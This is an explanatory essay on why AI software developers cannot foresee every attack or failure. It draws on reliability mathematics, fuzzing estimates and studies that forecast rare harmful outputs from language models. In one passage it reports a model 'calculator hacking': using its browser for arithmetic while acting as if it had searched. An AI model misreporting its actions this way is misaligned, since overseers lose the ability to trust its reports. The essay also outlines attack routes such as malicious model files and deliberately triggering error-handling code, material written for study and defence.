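# Why No Single Developer Can Foresee Every Attack on and Failure of Complex AI Software

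## The claim and the software it concerns

Distributed scrutiny is the examination of one piece of software by many parties independent of the organisation that wrote it. People who recommend it for AI usually start from the claim that the developers of a large AI system cannot foresee everything users will need, everything attackers will try, or every way the system will fail, and that outsiders can make up part of the difference. *Defend AI together or fail alone*, an opinion column in SC Media, applies this claim to agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), saying that no company can learn of every possible failure from its own agents. In Red Hat's *Strengthening open source defense layer*, Chris Wright, the software company's chief technology officer, writes that on AI security "no single company can act in isolation". The idea comes from the open-source programmers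 of the 1990s, who published their code and let strangers repair it.

### One request and the code it passes through

LinkedIn offers recruiters a product called Hiring Assistant, which searches the site's billion or so members for people who fit a job. Suppose a recruiter asks it for hospital pharmacists in Leeds with five years' experience. LinkedIn's own application receives the request. LinkedIn's engineering vice-president, Prashanthi Padmanabhan, told Computer Weekly that the company built the product on LangGraph, an agent toolkit from LangChain. The toolkit keeps track of the steps: run a search, read a profile, compare it with the job, write a summary.

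When a step needs a language model, the text goes through a single gateway that handles the company's requests to models. According to ZenML's *Building LinkedIn's First Production Agent*, the gateway manages quotas, applies moderation, and lets LinkedIn switch between OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and open models that LinkedIn has trained further and runs itself. LinkedIn built an early gateway in 2023 for a much simpler feature, which took a prompt and returned a string of text, as one of its engineers recalled in a talk for AI Engineer.

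If the gateway sends the request to Azure, LinkedIn sees nothing more until the answer returns. If the request stays in-house, it can go to vLLM, an open-source inference engine, which loads a trained model and answers many users' requests on shared hardware. Red Hat's *How vLLM accelerates AI inference* lists Hiring Assistant among the LinkedIn products that rely on it. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes what happens next. An API server splits the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model works on. A scheduler picks which waiting requests to advance at each step and manages a cache of intermediate results so that the engine need not recompute them for every new token. Worker processes, one per graphics chip, do the arithmetic. The model inside each worker is an object in PyTorch, a library for operations on large arrays of numbers, and the model's weights are the numbers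 in those arrays, fixed by training. The engine generates one token of the answer at a time, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. An eight-chip installation in vLLM's documentation runs 17 cooperating processes in this layer alone.

| Layer and usual writer | What the writer can observe | What the writer cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Application: the company that offers the service (LinkedIn) | Users' requests, results and complaints | How others trained the model; most of what happens inside borrowed code |
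| Agent toolkit: a specialist firm (LangChain) | Its own code and tests; problems that customers report | The tools and private data that each customer attaches |
| Gateway: the service company, a vendor or an open-source project | Requests and replies in its own installations | Why a model gave a reply; what happens in installations that other companies run |
| Inference engine: an open-source project (vLLM, which began at UC Berkeley) | Code, tests, reports from operators | Operators' traffic, and most of their settings and networks |
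| Numerical library: a foundation and its corporate contributors (PyTorch) | Whether each operation gives the right numbers on the hardware tested | What the numbers stand for in somebody's product |
| Model weights: an AI laboratory, then whoever trains the model further | Training data, test scores, traffic on its own service | Copies that others have downloaded and altered |

In this arrangement, different organisations know the code and how it is used. LinkedIn sees the traffic but did not write the engine, vLLM, whose programmers know its scheduler well but have never seen a recruiter's request. LinkedIn's engineers can read vLLM's source, and presumably some do, but they would understand it much better if they had designed it. Other companies also combine their own code with open-source software. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes every major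 deployment of a language model as proprietary layers on an open-source foundation.

### Faults, failures and the terms around them

The terms for what can go wrong come largely from work on dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure occurs when the service delivered to the user is incorrect.

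Suppose the programmers of an inference engine made a small mistake in the code that releases cache memory, so that when two requests finish in the same step, one block of memory goes back into use too early. This mistake is a fault, and it lies dormant, possibly for years, until two requests finish together. The cache then holds results computed from somebody else's text, which is an error. If the recruiter then reads a summary of the wrong candidate, that is a failure, but many errors never reach the user.

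A failure mode is a distinct way in which software can go wrong. Returning the wrong candidate's summary is one, and returning no answer is another. The fault behind such a failure is also a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it, for instance by timing requests to collide with a rival firm's and reading what comes back. (Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability more abstractly, as an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm.) An attack vector is the route by which the attacker reaches the vulnerability. For Hiring Assistant, one conceivable route is the text of a member's profile, which the member writes and the agent reads. Unit 42 describes another route, in which attackers upload a malicious model file to a trusted public repository, where it looks legitimate.

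The last term, operational profile, comes from reliability engineering. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as a quantitative description of how a system will be used. In practice, it is a list of the inputs and conditions a system meets, with a frequency for each. A crude profile for a recruiting tool would be nine short English requests in office hours for every long overnight job. A search box on the same engine would have a different profile, and The Stack's *LinkedIn touts vLLM brilliance for 50 AI use cases* reports that LinkedIn runs vLLM on thousands of hosts for more than 50 features. How often two requests finish in the same step, and so how often the imagined fault does damage, depends on the profile.

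### Three claims, and two senses of "foresee"

The claim about developers is really a bundle of three, and they need different evidence.

One concerns what users need from the software and how they use it. Eric Raymond, an American programmer, gives an example in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, his essay on how open-source projects work. Raymond maintained fetchmail, a program that collects email, and some European users pressed him for a way to limit how many messages it fetched per session, because they paid heavily for telephone time. He resisted for a long while. Other people used a feature for sorting a group's mail to run whole mailing lists, which he had not expected either. A gap of this kind counts as a failure under the definitions above even if the code does exactly what its specification requires, since Avižienis and colleagues also count cases where the specification described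 the job badly. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, acknowledges in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons* that it cannot anticipate all of AI's potential uses.

Attacks differ from unmet user needs because the person who has the information the developer lacks also has a reason to hide it. Users often write in to complain about an unmet need, but an attacker won't report a working method.

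The remaining claim is about failures that nobody intends. Raymond reports that, in common experience, bugs cluster at the interfaces between code written by different people, and that this experience underlies an older rule of software management. In a stack like LinkedIn's, nearly every boundary between layers is such an interface, and no single writer sees both sides of it. Avižienis and colleagues predicted that certain challenges would arise unexpectedly as systems grew too complex for anyone to comprehend.

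Taken literally, all three claims are hard to deny but not very informative, because a single missed case makes each of them true. The meaning of "foresee" matters much more. Being unable to foresee a particular flaw is very different from being unable to foresee that kind of flaw.

Model files show the difference between foreseeing a kind of attack and foreseeing each instance of it. Some formats for storing weights also allow executable code in the file, so loading a stranger's model can mean running a stranger's program. Nobody could have listed the malicious files in advance, but the kind of attack was foreseeable, and a developer who recognizes the kind can sometimes prevent every instance at once. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, did this with Safetensors. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, this weight format guarantees that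 a file cannot make the recipient's machine run an attacker's commands (remote code execution).

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) places model developers' foresight at roughly this level. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides responsibility for an agent's security among those who build it, those who offer it to users, the hosts of outside services, the makers of tools and the users themselves. It expects that model developers can anticipate the likely types of deployment and assess general risks. This foresight does not extend to what one customer will connect to the model on a given day.

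The distinction also affects what outsiders contribute. If the developer already knows the kind of flaw, outsiders contribute labour, and the developer could in principle have hired more people or changed the design instead. If the kind of flaw is new to the developer, outsiders contribute a perspective that extra staff with the same training might not have supplied. Later evidence about flaws that outsiders found therefore means different things in the two cases.

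Whether a kind of flaw was foreseeable depends on how broadly the kind is defined. A flaw described as "the program trusted its input" was foreseeable in 1975, but nobody could have foreseen the same flaw described in enough detail. In hindsight, people tend to choose the broad description. A fairer test is whether a competent developer could have learned where to look or what to change from a description in circulation before the discovery.

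### Raymond's remedy and its present forms

Raymond presented his essay in 1997. Its best-known sentence, from the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named it Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system and sometimes released new versions of its core more than once a day. In the fuller version, Raymond expects that with a large enough base of beta-testers (people who try unfinished releases) and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone."

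The longer wording is more careful. It is limited to "almost every" problem, and it requires people who work on the program, not just code that people could look at. It also separates finding a problem from fixing it. Torvalds had corrected Raymond on this last point, saying that the person who understands and fixes a problem is usually not the one who first found it, and that finding it is harder.

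Raymond also explained why having more people should help find bugs, even though adding programmers to a late project notoriously makes it later. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 pairs for 100 people. But people who hunt for bugs mostly do not need to talk to each other. They report to a small core, typically one to three developers. Each bug hunter has different habits and a different machine, and so tries a somewhat random sample of the states the program can get into. Critics have contested the law since 1999, but no other statement of the remedy has seriously rivaled it.

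The claim now covers models as well as code. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter with more than 270 signatories by early August 2026, argues that open-weight models let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Many signatories build on such models or sell services around them. The policy is in dispute, and Anthropic, which sells closed models, had not signed when Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

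Publication is one of several ways to let outsiders examine the software, and what they can find depends a good deal on what they are allowed to see.

Public source code gives the widest access to the program itself. Anyone can read vLLM or PyTorch, change it, and run it on their own machines without asking permission or meeting a deadline. Raymond thought this access led to better bug reports as well as more of them. Testers who cannot see the source tend to describe symptoms and omit the conditions that produced them, while a tester who can see it may identify the line at fault. Public weights are harder to examine than source code. Outsiders can download the model, run it, modify it and measure what happens, but they cannot read billions of numbers as they would a program, so they examine it mostly by experiment. Neither public code nor public weights give outsiders LinkedIn's gateway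 settings, its further-trained version of a model, or its traffic.

When a developer pays for or invites testing, it chooses what the testers can access. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for valid reports of vulnerabilities. It typically gives strangers access to the running product through the same interface customers use, along with legal permission to attack it within stated limits. A contracted team may get test accounts, internal documents or the source code for a few weeks under a confidentiality agreement. These outside testers are only partly independent, because the developer sets their scope and pays them.

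Appointed evaluators, such as government institutes or specialist evaluation groups, examine a system under an agreement or a legal mandate. They can receive material the public never gets, such as a model before its release, a version without its safety filters, or records of how the developer tested it. Few people have this access, and its depth and duration depend on terms that must be negotiated, often with the developer.

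None of these arrangements routinely shows an examiner what goes wrong inside the many other companies that run the same software. A proposal from August 2026 is meant to address that gap by collecting reports of AI incidents and near misses in confidence, telling those affected, identifying recurring control failures, and publishing recommendations based on that evidence. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes the proposal, which is still a draft on which the Linux Foundation has asked for comments.

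## Why one team's testing leaves rare faults in place

Suppose the imagined fault in the inference engine's cache, which does harm when two requests finish in the same step, causes a failure in one test out of 10,000. A team will probably miss it with 1,000 tests but almost certainly find it with 100,000. A rich developer could probably find any one fault like this alone by running enough tests, but that doesn't mean it could find all of them.

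The reliability of large systems improves much more slowly than this reasoning suggests. Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball explained why in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, work they first presented in 1996. Brady's company sold software to investment banks, Anderson worked on computer security at Cambridge, and Ball was a physicist at Warwick. They borrowed some of their mathematics from the physics of heat, but most of the argument works without it.

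### From one fault to a whole system

A single random test, drawn from a fixed mix of inputs such as the system's operational profile, triggers fault i with probability Eᵢ. Whenever a test fails, the team traces the fault and corrects it. Fault i therefore survives t independent tests with probability (1 − Eᵢ)^t, which is very close to e^(−Eᵢt) when Eᵢ is small. If each test takes an hour, the fault's mean time to failure, the average wait until it causes a failure, is 1/Eᵢ hours. A fault with a mean time to failure of 100 hours has a 37% chance of surviving 100 hours of tests and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 1,000.

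For the whole system, let E(t) be the rate at which tests fail after t hours of testing and repair. Each fault contributes its own rate, multiplied by the chance that it is still there:

E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt), where Σ means a sum over all the faults.

After testing for time t, faults with rates far above 1/t contribute almost nothing to the failure rate, because the team has already removed them. Faults with rates far below 1/t are nearly all still present, but each causes failures so seldom that it adds little. A single fault contributes most when Eᵢ = 1/t, where its term equals 1/(e × t), or about 0.37/t. After 1,000 hours of testing, the faults that matter are therefore mostly those with a mean time to failure of around 1,000 hours. After 10,000 hours, they are mostly those with a mean time to failure of around 10,000 hours, most of which were still present after the first 1,000 hours.

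If the system began with N₀ faults and none can contribute more than 0.37/t to the failure rate, the total rate cannot exceed 0.37N₀/t. Doubling the testing time t only halves this limit, even though the chance that any particular fault remains falls exponentially. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield published a proof in 1996 that 1/t is the worst case.

Brady and colleagues derived the bound another way. If N is the number of faults left and the team removes faults as fast as it finds them, at rate E, then dN = −E dt. The quantity N + Et then changes by −E dt + E dt + t dE = t dE, which is negative because E falls as testing goes on. N + Et therefore only decreases from its starting value N₀, so Et stays below some constant k smaller than N₀. Hence E ≤ k/t.

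They also claimed that large systems stay close to the ceiling, so that E ≈ k/t over a wide range. This happens if the faults are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with about as many causing a failure every 100 to 1,000 hours on average as every 1,000 to 10,000. The density of faults with rate ε is then k/ε. Each contributes ε e^(−εt), so the factor ε cancels, and the integral of k e^(−εt) over all rates is k/t.

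Suppose a toy program starts with 70 faults. Ten have a mean time to failure of 10 hours, ten have 100 hours, and so on up to ten with 10 million hours.

| Hours of testing | Chance that a given 100-hour fault survives | Expected faults left | Mean time to failure of the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 53 | 21 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 43 | 213 hours |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 33 | 2,130 hours |

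Each row represents ten times as much testing as the row above it, but only ten more faults removed. Nearly half of the original faults remain after 10,000 hours.

### The evidence for the law

The k/t pattern was observed before anyone derived it. In 1984 Adams, of IBM, published a review of the bug history of the company's mainframe operating systems, and the failure rate in those records fell as k/t. According to Brady and colleagues, his tables also show that the distribution of faults was nearly the same across many commercial products, following k/ε for the rare faults and a steeper slope for the frequent ones. Their reading depends on a correction, because they think Adams misdescribed what his tables measured.

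In 1991 Butler and Finelli concluded that software on which lives depend needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to have a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours. Under the k/t law, the mean time to failure after t hours of testing is t/k, so if k is 50, the same target requires 500,000 hours of testing. Testing for a target of one failure in a billion hours would take a single machine at least 114,000 years.

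The ceiling follows from the assumptions, but the claim that real systems are near it rests more on observation. If all the faults in a program had the same rate, testing would clear them exponentially and the program would soon be far below the ceiling. Brady and colleagues infer from the difficulty of debugging large systems that this isn't usually the case. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* lists what the model needs: enough faults for statistics to work, independence between them, random discovery, and repair as soon as the team finds a fault. The model applies to any consistently defined type of fault, including vulnerabilities. Anderson cites a study of vulnerability databases by Eric Rescorla, which found that discovery depleted the supply of vulnerabilities very slowly, if at all.

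Real repairs are imperfect, but replacing dN = −E dt with dN = −0.85E dt changes the analysis little. New code matters more, because its t starts again from zero. In a program assembled from well-tested parts, the newest parts dominate the failure rate. Anderson suggests that many products reach a rough balance where each release adds about as much unreliability as the last round of repairs removed. For an AI framework with frequent releases, the relevant t may be the age of the latest feature rather than the age of the project.

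### Why testing removes so few faults

The "Murphy's law" in the title of the 1996 work is the result that testing removes the fewest faults consistent with passing the tests. This happens because a program passes a test once the faults it triggers are gone, so faults that no test triggers stay in the program.

The formal version uses a quantity similar to free energy in physics, F = Σ pᵢ(log pᵢ + Eᵢt − 1)/t, where pᵢ is the chance that fault i survives. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives log pᵢ = −Eᵢt, which is the exponential law again. F is then at its minimum, −N/t, where N is the number of surviving faults. Brady and colleagues interpret this to mean that N is as large as it can be. In biology, the same mathematics describes something that helps a species, which adapts to a new environment with as few early deaths as possible and keeps its genetic variety. In software,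 the variety that remains consists of latent faults, which a later change in how people use the system may trigger.

If a component runs in only one of every n tests, then after t tests it has been tested only t/n times, so it has more faults left than code that runs constantly. But those faults also have fewer chances to do harm. The two effects cancel, and the component adds as much to the overall failure rate as one that runs constantly. This holds only for users who run the component as rarely as the tests did. An attacker who can make the program run it on every attempt will see it fail n times as often as those users do. Error-handling code is an obvious candidate for such an attack because it runs when something has already gone wrong. Anderson lists exception handling and device drivers among the dull parts of a product where security failures often occur.

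When a team has already tested software for a long time, more testing with the same habits tends to find few new faults. A second tester often finds several faults quickly in software that the first had tested until it seemed reliable.

### A million faults, each very rare

Anderson gives an extreme example of how this affects attack and defence. A system has a million faults, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours. Finding a particular fault is almost impossible, but together the faults cause an average of one failure every 1,000 hours. An attacker trying random inputs on one machine would therefore need about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to find some fault.

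If the defender tests for a million hours, a thousand times as long as the attacker, the chance of finding any particular fault is 1 − e^(−0.001), or about 0.1%. The defender therefore finds and repairs about 1,000 of the million faults, but the chance that the attacker's fault is among them is still only 0.1%. The remaining 999,000 faults cause a failure every 1,001 hours on average, so the defender's million hours of work delay the next attacker by about one hour. The defender would need about 690 million hours to have an even chance of removing the particular fault that the attacker will use.

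The attacker can use any fault, so the defender must already have found whichever one the attacker chooses. This asymmetry comes from the two sides' goals and exists whether or not either side can read the source code.

How well the example applies to real software depends on the mix of faults. A million equally rare faults is the worst arrangement for a defender, and Anderson presents it as extreme. Testing helps the defender more in a system that follows the k/t law. After the defender has tested for t hours, an attacker drawing on the same mix of inputs needs about t/k hours to find a fault. If k is 50 and the defender tests for a million hours, the attacker needs about 20,000, which is still only a fiftieth of the defender's effort. Neither side searches at random in practice, and if attackers are better at guessing where to look, they need an even smaller fraction.

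The example also treats the faults as unrelated, but faults often share a cause. One change can then remove many of them together, as the Safetensors format did for model files that run a stranger's code. Shared causes can help attackers too. Anderson describes the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, which had been in service for some 20 years without a known attack, mainly because few outsiders had examined them. After somebody published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

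### Estimating what remains

Even if testing cannot remove the rare faults, a developer might be able to use it to estimate how much risk is left. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, takes a method for this from ecology. A biologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many species, but the catch gives some indication of how many. The survey is nearly complete if most species turn up dozens of times and almost none turn up only once, whereas a catch full of species seen only once means that many more remain uncaught.

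The Good-Turing estimator uses this clue to estimate the probability that the next individual belongs to a species not yet seen. It divides the number of species seen exactly once (the singletons) by the size of the sample. If species i has probability pᵢ, then after n draws the chance that the next one is a new species is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. The expected number of singletons is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), and dividing this by n gives almost the same sum. With faults in place of species, this is also, to a close approximation, the sum that Brady and colleagues used for a system's failure rate, so the estimator uses the test record to estimate the failure rate that the k/t law predicts in general.

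Böhme treats each program input as an individual and the program's behaviour on it as its species. He ran a fuzzer, a tool that generates and tries random inputs, on libjpeg-turbo, an image-reading library used in many browsers. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash. Since there were no crashes to count, Böhme counted paths through the code instead. The fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, and dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path. This estimate also serves as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a new kind of crash, because only some new paths crash. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of paths taken exactly once had fallen to 95 and the estimate to 8 in 10 million.

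Estimates of how many paths remain are less reliable than estimates of what the next input will do. A related formula, which also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice, put the total at about 6,370 paths after 12 hours of fuzzing and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate of the total.

John Rushby, a computer scientist, objected in the 1990s to any such extrapolation. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour varies smoothly between them, but software is discontinuous, and one wrong bit can completely change its behaviour. A companion paper, *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), replies that the ecologists' estimators do not assume continuity. This is a good answer when the tests are random draws from a fixed source, which is all the estimators require.

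The estimate's main limitation is its reliance on a fixed source of inputs. If a flaw in a phone app appears only when the battery is low and the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, the estimate leaves that flaw out. It also leaves out failures that the test equipment doesn't recognise, such as an input that gives a user extra privileges without causing a crash. The estimate also assumes that inputs are drawn independently, but the best fuzzers adapt by concentrating on inputs that have proved productive. Böhme acknowledges these limitations. His estimate measures the risk from an attacker with a similar tool and no more resources than the tester.

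Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, rejects estimating vulnerabilities the way a biologist estimates the fish in a lake, by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. This method requires testers to tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, which is often unclear. The usual test is whether a single fix would resolve both, but somebody must decide what counts as a single fix. The two samples must also be independent, and Spring argues that program outputs are not.

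These objections weaken some estimates more than others. Estimating how many vulnerabilities remain requires knowing which ones are distinct, but estimating the chance that the next random input takes a new path does not, because the fuzzer's instrumentation defines each path exactly. The independence objection applies to adaptive fuzzers, as Böhme had already conceded, but much less to simple fuzzers that choose each input independently of earlier ones.

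Spring also argues that no procedure can list every insecure state of every program, because it would have to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no general procedure can do. Checking the states one by one is also impractical, since a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion of them. Spring concludes that there are always more vulnerabilities to find, and recommends putting money into fast patching and systems that withstand attack. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the theorem supports, because the theorem only rules out one method that works for all programs. A particular small program may still have no flaws of a particular kind, and specialised tools can sometimes prove this. For software the size of an inference engine, though, the practical conclusion seems right, and it matches the k/t law.

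### A thousand clean answers from a language model

Counting faults makes less sense for a language model, because often no single line of code is responsible for a dangerous answer. The model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can refuse a question once and give a harmful answer when asked again. A developer can instead measure how often the model gives harmful answers.

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 random test queries and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of that result is (1 − r)^1000, which equals 5% when r is about 0.3%. So the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 0.3%, which allows anywhere from zero to about 3 million failures across a billion queries. In general, if no test query fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of queries. Showing that failures are rarer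 than one in a billion would therefore take about 3 billion queries without a failure.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures that a single try misses. It gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any of the tricks people use to get around a model's training. When each model answered each request once, always choosing its most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. When each model gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to every request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74% for Llama and 17.9% for Olmo. Another model judged the answers, and even rare errors in its judgments could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would be counted as having a harmful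 answer even if none did. The general finding probably holds, because the five models' results differed so much under the same judge, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

The limit of 3 divided by n uses only the fact that each test passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use how close each test came to failing. For each query they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that were both refused may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a trillion, and the first deserves far more attention.

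Jones and colleagues next estimate how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that the top scores should often fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the size of the real deployment.

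As an invented example of the extrapolation, suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^(−8), and the worst in a thousand has 10^(−4). Testing ten times as many queries has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^(−2), and the worst in 100,000 will have 10^(−1), or one harmful answer in ten. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries could therefore predict these failures, even though the test itself showed nothing alarming.

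The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used small subsets to forecast what would happen in larger ones. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The summary result they put first is better. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. When the forecast for the highest probability was wrong, it was usually too high, which is the safer direction. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

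A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error across those worst-query forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Most of the tests also used a stand-in for the real danger, the probability that the model would write one particular sentence. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but a model can give the same instructions in countless ways. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method was right 75% of the time in predicting when the worst query would get useful instructions more often than not.

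They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when every query gets a single reply. That chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues state two assumptions that limit these findings. The first is that attackers don't study the model and adapt their queries in response. The second is that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so deployment brings more queries but no new kinds. The second assumption held in their experiments because one prompt generated both sets of queries. They suggest that past usage or a small public trial could supply suitable test queries, and they leave changes in the distribution to later work.

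### Tests of the forecast in 2026

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real users' messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each message by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

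They trace the error to three sources. The first is noise from fitting a line to a few points. With ten points and the usual way of ranking them, this noise pushes the forecast upwards, which is consistent with the mostly high forecasts that Jones and colleagues got. The second is that the top scores may curve away from a straight line. The third and most serious is a rare kind of input missing from the test set. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if scores on common inputs reveal little about scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can do better.

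The researchers' own remedy is to train the model until its worst failures fall on the line used to forecast them. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The training needs safeguards because a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. Without them, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The training also requires examples of the rare kind of input, so it does not help with kinds that nobody has thought of.

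Angell and colleagues improved a different part of the method, the stand-in sentence. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, collect those answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the unaltered model would be to produce it. This estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 are enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. Altering the activity requires the model's weights, so outsiders can do it only for open-weight models. They also found that similar queries can have very different rates of harmful answers. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings.

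In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model write at enormous length. Their method needs only the model's replies, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It keeps the prompts with the most extreme replies, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach a one-in-10,000 event, and the whole estimate can take as few as 200 evaluations. But the probability applies to an artificial mix of prompts, which the researchers assemble from another model's vocabulary, and it changes with the mix. They warn against reading it as a forecast of what real users will meet. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is similarly limited, since it gives precise probabilities for single-token outputs over random inputs.

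The developer of a widely used chatbot can test a new model on its own traffic, which is better than an artificial mix. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations from an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, a 21-fold difference. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulation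 did not reproduce the live system closely enough.

Outsiders can also do this, though less accurately, using public WildChat conversations. When these replaced OpenAI's recent traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a surprisingly small increase given that the chats date from 2023 and 2024.

Even testing with the real traffic cannot reliably detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. They add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million simulated ones. The sample also excluded some kinds of traffic, which a larger sample would still have missed. For the chatbot forecasts, OpenAI left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic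 from programs that other companies build on its models, so a request like the recruiter's search for pharmacists in Leeds would not have been included.

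## Conditions of use the developer does not see

A reliability estimate holds only for the operational profile, or pattern of use, on which it is based. A developer can measure how often an inference engine fails under the traffic in its own laboratory, but the engine may fail at a very different rate under a customer's traffic.

### A well-tested tenth of a program

Brady and colleagues describe a debugging team that runs all its tests on one K-th of a program. To keep the arithmetic simple, they assume that the program divides cleanly into parts of equal quality. After t tests, the team's part is as well debugged as it would have been after Kt random tests of the whole program, because only one random test in K would have landed there. In the k/t law, k is therefore proportional to the share of the program that the team tests.

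The toy program with 70 faults shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose it has ten equal parts, each with one fault from every band, from 10 hours up to 10 million. A team that tests one part for 1,000 hours will then see a failure about every 2,130 hours, a rate that testers of the whole program reached only after 10,000 hours. A customer who uses all ten parts equally will see about one failure an hour, because nine-tenths of that use is of untested code. The team's measurement is correct only for its own inputs. Brady and colleagues conclude that such measurements give virtually no information about how the program will perform in a customer's environment.

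The same arithmetic explains why a second tester often finds a failure quickly. A tester who starts on a different tenth of the toy program finds the first failure in under an hour on average. Different habits are enough for this, even if the newcomer is no more skilled than the first team. Mature developers therefore use several test stages run by different people.

Real programs divide less cleanly. Every request to an inference engine passes through the same scheduler, so testing one feature also tests code that the others use, and the gap between testing and customer use is usually much smaller than in the toy program. The gap can widen again when people put old code to a new use. Help Net Security's *Open-source security in AI* describes libraries older than generative AI that now encounter error states their developers never thought possible.

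### Thirty settings and a billion configurations

Testing every configuration that a customer could choose can take a developer decades. A program with 30 on/off settings has 2^30 configurations, or about 1.07 billion. At one test a second, trying each once would take 34 years, and every additional on/off setting doubles the time.

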